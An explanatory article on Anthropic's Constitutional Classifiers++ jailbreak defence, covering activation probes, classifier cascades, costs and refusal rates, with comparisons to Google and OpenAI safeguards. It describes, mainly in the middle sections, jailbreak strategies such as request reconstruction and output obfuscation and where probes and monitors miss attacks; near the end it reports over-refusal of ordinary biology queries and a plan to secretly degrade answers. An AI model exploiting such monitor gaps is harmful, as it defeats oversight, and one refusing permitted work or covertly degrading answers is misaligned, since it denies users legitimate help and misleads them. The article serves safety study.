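# Anthropic's next-generation Constitutional Classifiers (Constitutional Classifiers++)

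## The first Constitutional Classifiers and the change to reading both sides of a conversation

Constitutional Classifiers++ is a defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards and produce content it should refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in January 2026 as the successor to its Constitutional Classifiers of February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the full technical account. In both generations, classifiers check the conversation between a user and the guarded model and cut off the model's answer if it turns harmful. In the new system, a detector attached to the guarded model screens all traffic using very little compute, and only suspicious exchanges go to a separate language model, which judges the answer together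 with the prompt. The 2025 system judged prompts and answers separately, which caused problems that led to most of the later changes.

### Why one domain gets its own guards

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with weapons, but that training holds up poorly against a determined attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a large set of synthetic jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no other protection, and 86% of them succeeded. They had also tried training a model on the attacks that worked, but what it learned did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

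The classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic deployed them in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

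Anthropic most wants to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice trying to misuse a model would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts also typically lack the knowledge to check scientific claims, so they need answers they can rely on. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would therefore be of little use to them.

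Sharma and colleagues estimate this roughly. Suppose a process has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a novice with an unguarded model gets each one right with probability 0.95. The whole process then succeeds about 8% of the time. Now suppose the safeguards leave the novice with full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success drops to 0.5. A typical attempt has 30 good steps and 20 poor ones, so it succeeds with probability 0.95³⁰ × 0.5²⁰, or about two in ten million. They put the reduction at roughly five orders of magnitude and call the model illustrative, which is fair, since nearly all of the reduction comes from compounding the lower chance of success over 20 steps. Someone who can notice a failed step and ask again would do much better.

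The argument also stops applying when a small amount of help is enough to do harm, because a jailbreak then does not have to be universal to be dangerous. Anthropic concedes that its protection is lower in such cases. It considers them less likely, but does not claim much certainty.

### The system of February 2025

The 2025 system starts from a constitution, a list of written rules on permitted and forbidden content. (Anthropic also uses the word for a different document, which describes Claude's character.) The constitution for chemical weapons lists forbidden topics, such as the production of scheduled chemicals, and many harmless ones, from school chemistry to cooking. The harmless topics are included to keep the classifiers from treating all chemistry as suspect.

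A language model without safety training then writes prompts and answers in all these categories, and a second model filters out accidental refusals. Anthropic also translates and paraphrases the examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses an automated attacker to invent new jailbreaks. Human contractors supply ordinary, harmless queries. This process produces a large labelled training set without hand labelling, and when a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate the data again.

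On this data Anthropic fine-tuned two classifiers, both from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer while the guarded model is still writing it, token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and stops the stream as soon as the score passes a threshold. It has to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. For most of its training, its prediction at token *t* was a mixture:

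$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here *z* is the logit, the classifier's raw score at a token, and σ turns it into a probability. The second term takes the highest probability so far, which matches real use because stopping the stream is irreversible. But the maximum depends on a single token, so training on it from the start tends to be unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore started ω at 0 and raised it to 1 over the first three quarters of training. An answer stopped midway may already have revealed harmful information. In a test on 10,000 attacks, 117 of the cut-off answers contained such information.

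Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The paper by Sharma and colleagues supports all three results, but each applies more narrowly than it first appears.

- **The fall from 86% to 4.4%** comes from synthetic attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions. The researchers had first thrown out every prompt that failed against a model without safety training, so 86% describes a selected set of attacks and not what happens in the wild.
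- **The 23.7%** is an estimate from Anthropic's list prices, applied to 1,000 sampled conversations. These had prompts of about 19,300 tokens and answers of about 600 on average, so nearly all the extra text that the classifiers processed was prompt.
- **The 0.38 points** come from 5,000 conversations and are not statistically significant. They also belong to the chemical-weapons rules alone. With the broader CBRN constitution, the same improved method refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

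In addition to the scripted tests, 183 active participants in an invitation-only programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None of them got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

The public challenge of February 2025 is the more informative test because it used a version with fewer refusals. In it, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight chemical-weapons questions. For five days nobody passed all eight. Then four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. In its January 2026 summary, Anthropic says the universal jailbreak was found in "a bug bounty program", which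 makes it easy to confuse the public challenge with the invitation-only programme, where nobody found one.

### Two ways around separate classifiers

The two classifiers were meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. An attacker could ask for the answer in a form that the output classifier would not recognise, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code or otherwise made the answer unintelligible on its own. This defence depends on the input classifier catching the prompt, because the output classifier has only the disguised text to assess.

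Anthropic's announcement of the new system describes two kinds of attack, found in later testing, that exploit this. In a reconstruction attack, the harmful request is split into pieces that look harmless individually, and the guarded model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who has not read the prompt.

Such attacks also give the attacker worse answers, because a model that must decode a request or disguise its reply has less capacity left for the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right when asked normally, 49% under one jailbreak, and 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

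Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring in 2025, when it argued in its safety case that jailbreaks which substantially reduce a model's abilities are unlikely to help an attacker much. In 2026, it was worried by the gap between the two jailbreaks, because if the loss of ability depends so heavily on the method, someone can probably find a method that loses less.

A follow-up from Anthropic supports the worry. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. On the same scale, Opus 4 had lost 56% and 34% under the two jailbreaks above. Stronger models decode better, so they lose less accuracy to the decoding. Accuracy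 still fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions of recall, and GPQA Diamond was among the worst affected. The study covers one family of models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and most of its 28 jailbreaks do not get past the current classifiers. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models stop relying on the loss, and these figures make it hard to justify continuing to do so.

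### The exchange classifier

Anthropic first addressed this by replacing the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the model's output together with the input that prompted it. The classifier scores the prompt, then scores the conversation again after each new batch of output tokens, and stops the answer if the score passes the threshold.

Most disguised answers fool only a reader who hasn't seen how the disguise works, and the prompt usually explains it because the guarded model needs to know too. A classifier that reads both sides can check an answer full of innocent words against the instruction that gave those words another meaning. Seeing the answer also helps when an attacker splits a request into pieces, which may look harmless until the model begins to respond to the combined request. The classifier can still miss these connections, and it is a smaller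 model than the one it guards, but in tests with human attackers, the change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half.

The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute. The old output classifier processed only the answer, which was about a thirtieth of the length of the prompt in the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled. The exchange classifier has to take the prompt into account at every check, so a long prompt adds compute each time. The 50% is relative to a version of the two-classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison. It can't be combined with the 23.7% figure from 2025, which was a price-based estimate for other models. The increase was large enough that Anthropic looked for a two-stage design that would use less compute.

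### What a threshold has to do with it

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the system blocks the conversation if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more innocent users. An attack success rate (the share of a fixed set of harmful jailbreak exchanges that a classifier fails to flag) is therefore not very informative by itself, because any classifier can reach 0% by refusing everybody.

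To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of real chat logs. They then count how many stored jailbreaks each classifier misses. Because all the classifiers refuse the same share of WildChat, one that misses fewer jailbreaks is better at telling harmful from harmless.

WildChat is a convenient but somewhat odd dataset to measure against. Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record what they typed (*WildChat*, 2024). It holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). The users knew they were on a free research service rather than their own account, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that this may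 have drawn more sensitive or forbidden requests than usual. Some of the logs are tagged as adversarial, mainly because they contain jailbreak attempts.

So a refusal on WildChat is not always a mistake, and a 0.1% refusal rate there does not mean that 0.1% of the people who use Claude today would be refused. The rate is still useful for ranking the classifiers in the 2026 paper, since they all face the same conversations. It is not useful for comparing them with the 2025 system, because Sharma and colleagues also used WildChat but set looser limits. They allowed refusals on up to 5% of single-turn queries and, on longer conversations, up to half a percentage point more refusals than an unguarded model. The first system's 4.4% attack success rate and the rates in the 2026 paper come from different attacks at different levels of strictness, so the difference between them is a poor measure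 of how much the classifiers improved.

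## How a probe reads harm from the model's own activations

The exchange classifier needs so much compute because it is a second language model that processes a conversation the guarded model has already processed. Constitutional Classifiers++ instead screens traffic with a linear probe, which turns numbers the guarded model computes anyway into a harm score.

### The probe and its cost

A language model is a stack of layers. As it processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. The activations at a token depend on all the text before it, so they hold much of what the model has worked out about the conversation so far. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, which is why a weighted sum can often detect them. A linear probe is such a sum:

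$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at token *t*, *W* holds one weight per activation, and *b* is a constant. The expression in brackets is the logit, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training changes only *W* and *b*, not the guarded model. The activations at each answer token already reflect the prompt, so the probe takes both the prompt and the answer into account, as the exchange classifier does, without processing any text again.

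Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on *L* layers of width *d* takes 2*Ld* operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they take to have 46 layers of width 4,096. A small external classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion operations per token, or two per parameter.

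The 8 billion figure appears correct. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4B model about 3.9 billion parameters, not counting the part that handles images. But the larger model's dimensions look wrong. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which draws on the models' open-source code, lists 62 layers of width 5,376. The figure of 46 layers may come from the previous generation's Gemma 2 27B, for which *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gives that number. With the corrected dimensions, the probe takes about 667,000 operations, which is still a tiny fraction of the external classifier's work (one part in 12,000 instead of one in 21,000).

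### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The probe is harder to train than to run because each exchange in the training data has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to produce a score at every token while the guarded model is still writing. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training labels the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the score that best fits both labels is 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

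The output classifier of 2025 had the same difficulty, and Anthropic dealt with it by training on the highest score so far. For the probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two different changes. They average the logits over a sliding window of *M* = 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

A single odd token can get a high score in a harmless conversation, and one high score is enough to stop an answer. In the average, that token counts for only a sixteenth, whereas harmful content usually keeps the scores high for many tokens in a row. In live use they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the average so far:

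$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$$

With this method, the system stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. Constitutional Classifiers++ didn't try training with it, because the window already worked well.

The other change is to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. At each token they compute the binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label *y*. It is close to zero when the probe is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. They then add up the token losses with unequal weights:

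$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The weights are a softmax over the tokens' logits, so the tokens with the highest logits get most of the weight. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. With a very small τ, only the token with the highest logit counts, and with a very large one, the loss becomes a plain mean over the tokens. Anthropic uses τ = 1.

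Suppose, for example, that the averaged logits at three positions are −4, −3 and +2. The probe then classifies the text as harmless at the first two positions and harmful at the third.

| Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.002 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.007 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| +2 | 0.991 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| **Plain mean** | | **2.40** | **0.73** |
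| **Weighted loss** | | **0.16** | **2.11** |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has scored it correctly, yet the plain mean loss is 2.40. Nearly all of that loss comes from the opening, where a low score was correct, so training would reduce it mainly by raising the scores of harmless text. The weighted loss is only 0.16 because the low scores before the harm appears get almost no weight.

If the exchange is harmless, the +2 is a false alarm. The plain mean, which gives the two good scores equal weight, is 0.73. The weighted loss is 2.11, nearly three times as much. The larger penalty suits the system because one false alarm cuts off the answer, however well the probe scored the rest.

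The weights are relative, so a probe that gives everything a low score is still penalized on a harmful exchange. If all three logits were −4, each would get a third of the weight and the loss would be 4.02. The weights also depend on each logit's sign. If they depended only on its size, the −4 in the opening would dominate, and the loss for the harmful exchange would be 3.43, which is higher than with no weighting.

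### Results on stored attacks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4. They used about a quarter of their training exchanges and found that using more did not help. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to draw out CBRN information, excluding any red-teamer whose work had gone into the training data. They compared it with two external classifiers on the same exchanges, a small one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one built on an internal model about a third of that size. They set all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

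The probe missed fewer attacks than the extra-small classifier and nearly matched the small one. It did this with only a weighted sum, although the sum draws on the activations of a much larger model. Its attack success rate was about 1.4% when it used all layers and higher when it used fewer. Smoothing and weighting each helped alone, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the running maximum from 2025, with or without that method's gradual start, probably because the softmax can spread the training signal over several suspicious tokens. Windows of around 16 tokens gave the best results.

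The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, although the paper gives no figure. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on WildChat can still differ considerably in how often they flag requests from chemists and biologists. The extra flags would be a serious fault if the probe blocked conversations by itself, but they matter less in a first stage, where a flag only sends the exchange to another classifier.

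The 1.4% rate is probably somewhat too low. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after part of the harmful answer had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate the rate. They also compared window sizes and losses on the same kind of stored attack, which tends to favour the design they chose. They cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Prompts in Anthropic's 2025 traffic sample were nearly that long on average, so many real conversations must be longer than any in the test.

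### How to combine the scores of many tokens

Length was a problem in Anthropic's first attempt, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reused the guarded model's computation to try to detect requests about biological weapons. They looked only at prompts, and trained on about 70,000 synthetic ones, half of them harmful.

Researchers tested linear probes and a more compute-intensive method, which reuses most of the guarded model's computation and retrains only its last layers as a classifier. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. Retraining one layer roughly matched a separate classifier 25% of the model's size, and retraining up to 16 layers gave no clear further improvement. The comparison gives more weight to low false-alarm rates, between 0.1% and 10%, where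 a deployed classifier would have to operate.

A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier in the study, because averaging over a long text hides a short dangerous passage. The researchers got much better results by scoring each token, taking a moving average of the scores and using its highest value. They applied the moving average only after training, and the 2026 probe improves on this by including it in training.

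In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their best probes took the whole text into account instead of relying on the highest token score, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend more on its context than on any one passage. One of these designs also uses a softmax, but to merge all the token scores into a single score for the text, so it doesn't have to handle a harmless opening in the way that Anthropic's probe does.

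On data unlike their training set, these probes gave a high-stakes conversation a higher score than a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. Language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed comparably but used about a million times as much compute. But at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%. A single word could also cause a false alarm. The probe flagged a harmless question about an emergency exit, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A similar sensitivity to words could explain why Anthropic's probe flags more harmless science, though nobody has shown that it does.

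Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account of where probes fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In all but one comparison, they trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on harder material, including much longer prompts. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks contained a short harmful request within a similar amount of code. The table compares three of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

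| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

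The plain average misses almost every long attack, for the reason Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had given. Their moving average finds nearly all of them but causes many false alarms, since a few tokens in a million harmless ones are bound to score high. It also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. As a compromise, Google selected a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest average as its score. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, to look for better designs, it also produced ones that rely on a maximum.

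The selected probe solves most of the length problem without training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much. It still misses about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of the newly disguised ones, both about twice Flash's rate. Kramár and colleagues consider jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations only partly solved. Google has nevertheless drawn on this work to deploy probes in Gemini.

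These numbers don't apply directly to Anthropic's probe. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work. Google's probes also processed only prompts and used a single layer, while Anthropic's uses all layers. But Anthropic's smoothed probe is similar to the moving-average one, and its published test stops at 20,000 tokens. It is not known how many false alarms or missed attacks it would produce on prompts fifty times longer.

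### Whether a probe is harder to fool

Anthropic has argued that a probe has an advantage beyond needing little compute: an attacker can disguise a model's text more easily than manipulate its internal representations. This makes sense because the guarded model has to work out what a disguised request means to answer it usefully, and that meaning should then show up in its activations even if neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful. A separate, smaller classifier might never be able to decode the request.

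Some evidence supports this argument. Google's selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues also cite Youstra and others, who found that probes defend better than language models against requests written in cipher, where the argument should apply best. But the probe did much worse than Flash on the newly disguised attacks, so its advantage depends on how the attack is disguised.

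Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic raise the more serious objection. They warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model being attacked. The attacker's text controls the activations that the probe depends on, and a linear probe responds to only one direction in them, so an attacker needs to keep that one score low while still getting the model to answer. Research on evading probes has found them sensitive to targeted attacks, and McKenzie and colleagues cite this research as a reason not to rely on a single probe. However, these attacks often require access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for Claude.

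None of Anthropic's comparisons between probes and separate classifiers shows whether internal representations are harder to manipulate, because all of them use stored attacks. The red-teamers in the 2025 study had attacked different models, and they had no access to the probes or knowledge of them. The 7,000 exchanges of 2026 are also a fixed set, so they cannot show how attackers would adapt to the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues claim that the probe's mistakes differ from those of an external classifier, which is a good reason to combine the two, but they do not claim that internal representations are harder to manipulate. The relevant evidence for that stronger claim is the red-teaming of the finished system, in which people attacked a model with the probe in place.

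## How the two stages are combined, what they cost and how often they refuse

Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade because the probe flags too much harmless science to block conversations by itself. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute.

### Escalating instead of refusing

Since a flag at the first stage doesn't by itself lead to a refusal, that stage can often flag harmless exchanges, and its threshold can be much lower than that of a classifier that blocks by itself. The threshold also has to be low, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

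Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade without probes. Its first stage was the extra-small classifier from the probe tests, and its second was the small classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage takes about a third as much compute to run as the second. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming data, so about 10% of all traffic went on to the second stage.

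If the first stage costs *C*₁ per exchange, the second costs *C*₂, and a fraction *f* of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half as much. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which is the share the researchers report.

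Under this formula, the design's compute could not fall below 0.33 even if the first stage escalated nothing. Further savings had to come mainly from a first stage that needed less compute, and a probe needs almost none.

### The final design

In the final system, a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. On real traffic, this happened to about 5.5% of exchanges. The system then combines the two logits:

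$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The second-stage classifier doesn't decide alone, so Anthropic's comparison of escalation to referring a request to a manager is slightly off. The classifier can overrule the probe only if it is confident enough. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero (a threshold chosen here for illustration), and the probe gives a logit of +3. If the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = +0.75, and the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed. If the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.15 and the exchange passes.

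The probe has 55% of the weight, but its influence also depends on how widely each set of logits varies. The other classifier could dominate despite its smaller weight if its logits were more extreme.

The researchers tested combined scores on the same roughly 7,000 stored attacks they used to test the probe. They took weighted averages of the scores from different pairs of classifiers and set every combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together missed the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers improved only modestly on the better one, although that pair takes more compute to run.

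Averaging helps only to the extent that two classifiers make different mistakes. If their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their plain average has variance

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging the two scores halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but gains nothing if their errors are identical (ρ = 1). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how similarly the classifiers ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed with each other less than the two external classifiers did. Since these exchanges were all attacks, this suggests that the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier tend to miss different ones.

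The most likely reason is that the external classifiers each process the text with a small model of their own, while the probe uses the computations of the much larger guarded model. Training may also have contributed, because the probe learned from graded scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 rather than from the original yes-or-no labels. The researchers found that both kinds of label gave similar performance, but probes that perform similarly can still make different mistakes.

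The researchers also chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they used to compare the pairs, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are. The effect is probably small for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier, because equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The first detects whether a conversation concerns biology at all, partly from the model's activations. The second, a model trained to reason about safety rules, then decides whether to block the answer. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the first stage already looks for harm, and its score counts towards the final decision.

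### What the system costs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four systems, with the compute of their rebuilt two-classifier system set to 100.

| System | Relative compute | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without probes | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

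The claimed 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43). The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the older two-classifier system and about eightfold relative to the cascade without probes (27.8 / 3.5 ≈ 7.9).

Most of the eightfold saving comes from removing the old first stage, which used 21.4 of the 27.8 total compute in the cascade without probes. The second stage used the other 6.4, or 23%, while processing a tenth of the traffic. By the cost formula, it would have used about 64 on all traffic. The final system sends 5.5% of traffic to a second stage built on the same model, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, the figure in the table. Escalating fewer exchanges therefore saves only another 2.9.

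Only part of the earlier fall from 150 to 27.8 is due to the cascade. The single exchange classifier was built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier. They take this as a sign of how much engineering improvements matter. The calculation above suggests a reduction of about 2.3 times (150 / 64), so "threefold" may overstate it. Even at 2.3, the newer classifier accounts for as much of the reduction as the cascade does.

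In tests on stored data, the paper also reports a larger, hundredfold reduction in compute compared with running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange. This implies that only about 1% of exchanges need the second stage. In production 5.5% needed it, which makes the reduction about 18-fold.

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. It doesn't explain the calculation, but 3.5% of the 23.7% overhead reported in 2025 is 0.83%, which rounds to 1%. If that is the source, the estimate is rough, because the two percentages refer to different versions of the old system. The system was also tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model than Opus 4, and the same classifiers would probably take up a larger share of its compute.

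### How often it refuses

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, or (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.38, but the two rates measure different things. The 0.38 figure, from 2025, is the percentage-point increase in refusals over an unguarded model, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new classifiers flagged.

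The rates in the table make a fairer comparison. The final system's refusal rate was 0.050%, about a third lower than the rebuilt old system's 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. When the probe was added to the cascade, the rate rose by about 40%, from 0.036% to 0.050%. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science could explain the increase, since its score counts towards the final decision, but the researchers didn't test this.

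These differences are only hundredths of a percentage point, and the systems were not all measured on the same traffic. The final system's rate comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025, and January 1, 2026, in which it scored real conversations and logged what it would have blocked, but blocked nothing. The paper also describes the rates in its comparison as coming from the first week after each deployment, which doesn't match the month given for the final system. A higher refusal rate can be worth accepting if the system stops more attacks, and the final system did best in red-teaming.

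Anthropic's announcement gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on "harmless queries", but the figure in the paper includes every flagged query, harmful or not. The share of traffic wrongly refused is therefore at most 0.05%, and lower if some of the flags were correct.

Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500, which is less than 1% of those escalated.

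The average refusal rate over all traffic can be much lower than the rate for the people most likely to be refused. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell among them, the system would refuse 5% of those exchanges. The 1% is only an illustration, and Anthropic's paper and announcement give no refusal rate for scientists. OpenAI does publish a figure of this kind, from tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%.

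### Over-refusal on Claude Fable 5

Refusals became a much more visible problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who use Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they set up a fallback.

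At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and conceded that they were stricter than ideal. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05% because a session can contain many exchanges, the classifiers cover more subjects, and Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it was no longer confident that this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research.

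The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that asking "What is protein?" the day after the release caused a switch to the weaker model, although the same question later got a normal answer. The loudest complaints were about a different safeguard, Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when a request appeared to be about developing frontier AI models. Within two days, after an outcry from researchers, Anthropic began openly sending those requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

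Anthropic responded to the complaints about biology in August with *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company acknowledges that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, and argues that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It has since rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier.

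In Anthropic's own tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the improvement should be in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Anthropic doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after the change, so it is unclear how often biologists still encounter them. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

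These complaints concern the design of Constitutional Classifiers++ only if they are about Fable 5 safeguards that use it. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that it modelled the cybersecurity safeguard on its constitutional classifiers. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic. For flagged conversations, the decision combines the probe's verdict with that of a separate language model.

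Anthropic has not made clear how its biology and chemistry classifiers are designed. The card's overview of safeguards lists the blocking classifiers used on all of Anthropic's recent frontier models and new ones that detect the topic, but doesn't explain how either kind works. The August post describes the biology classifiers as smaller AI systems trained from a constitution and doesn't mention a probe. The biology and chemistry classifiers may use the published cascade, but neither source confirms this.

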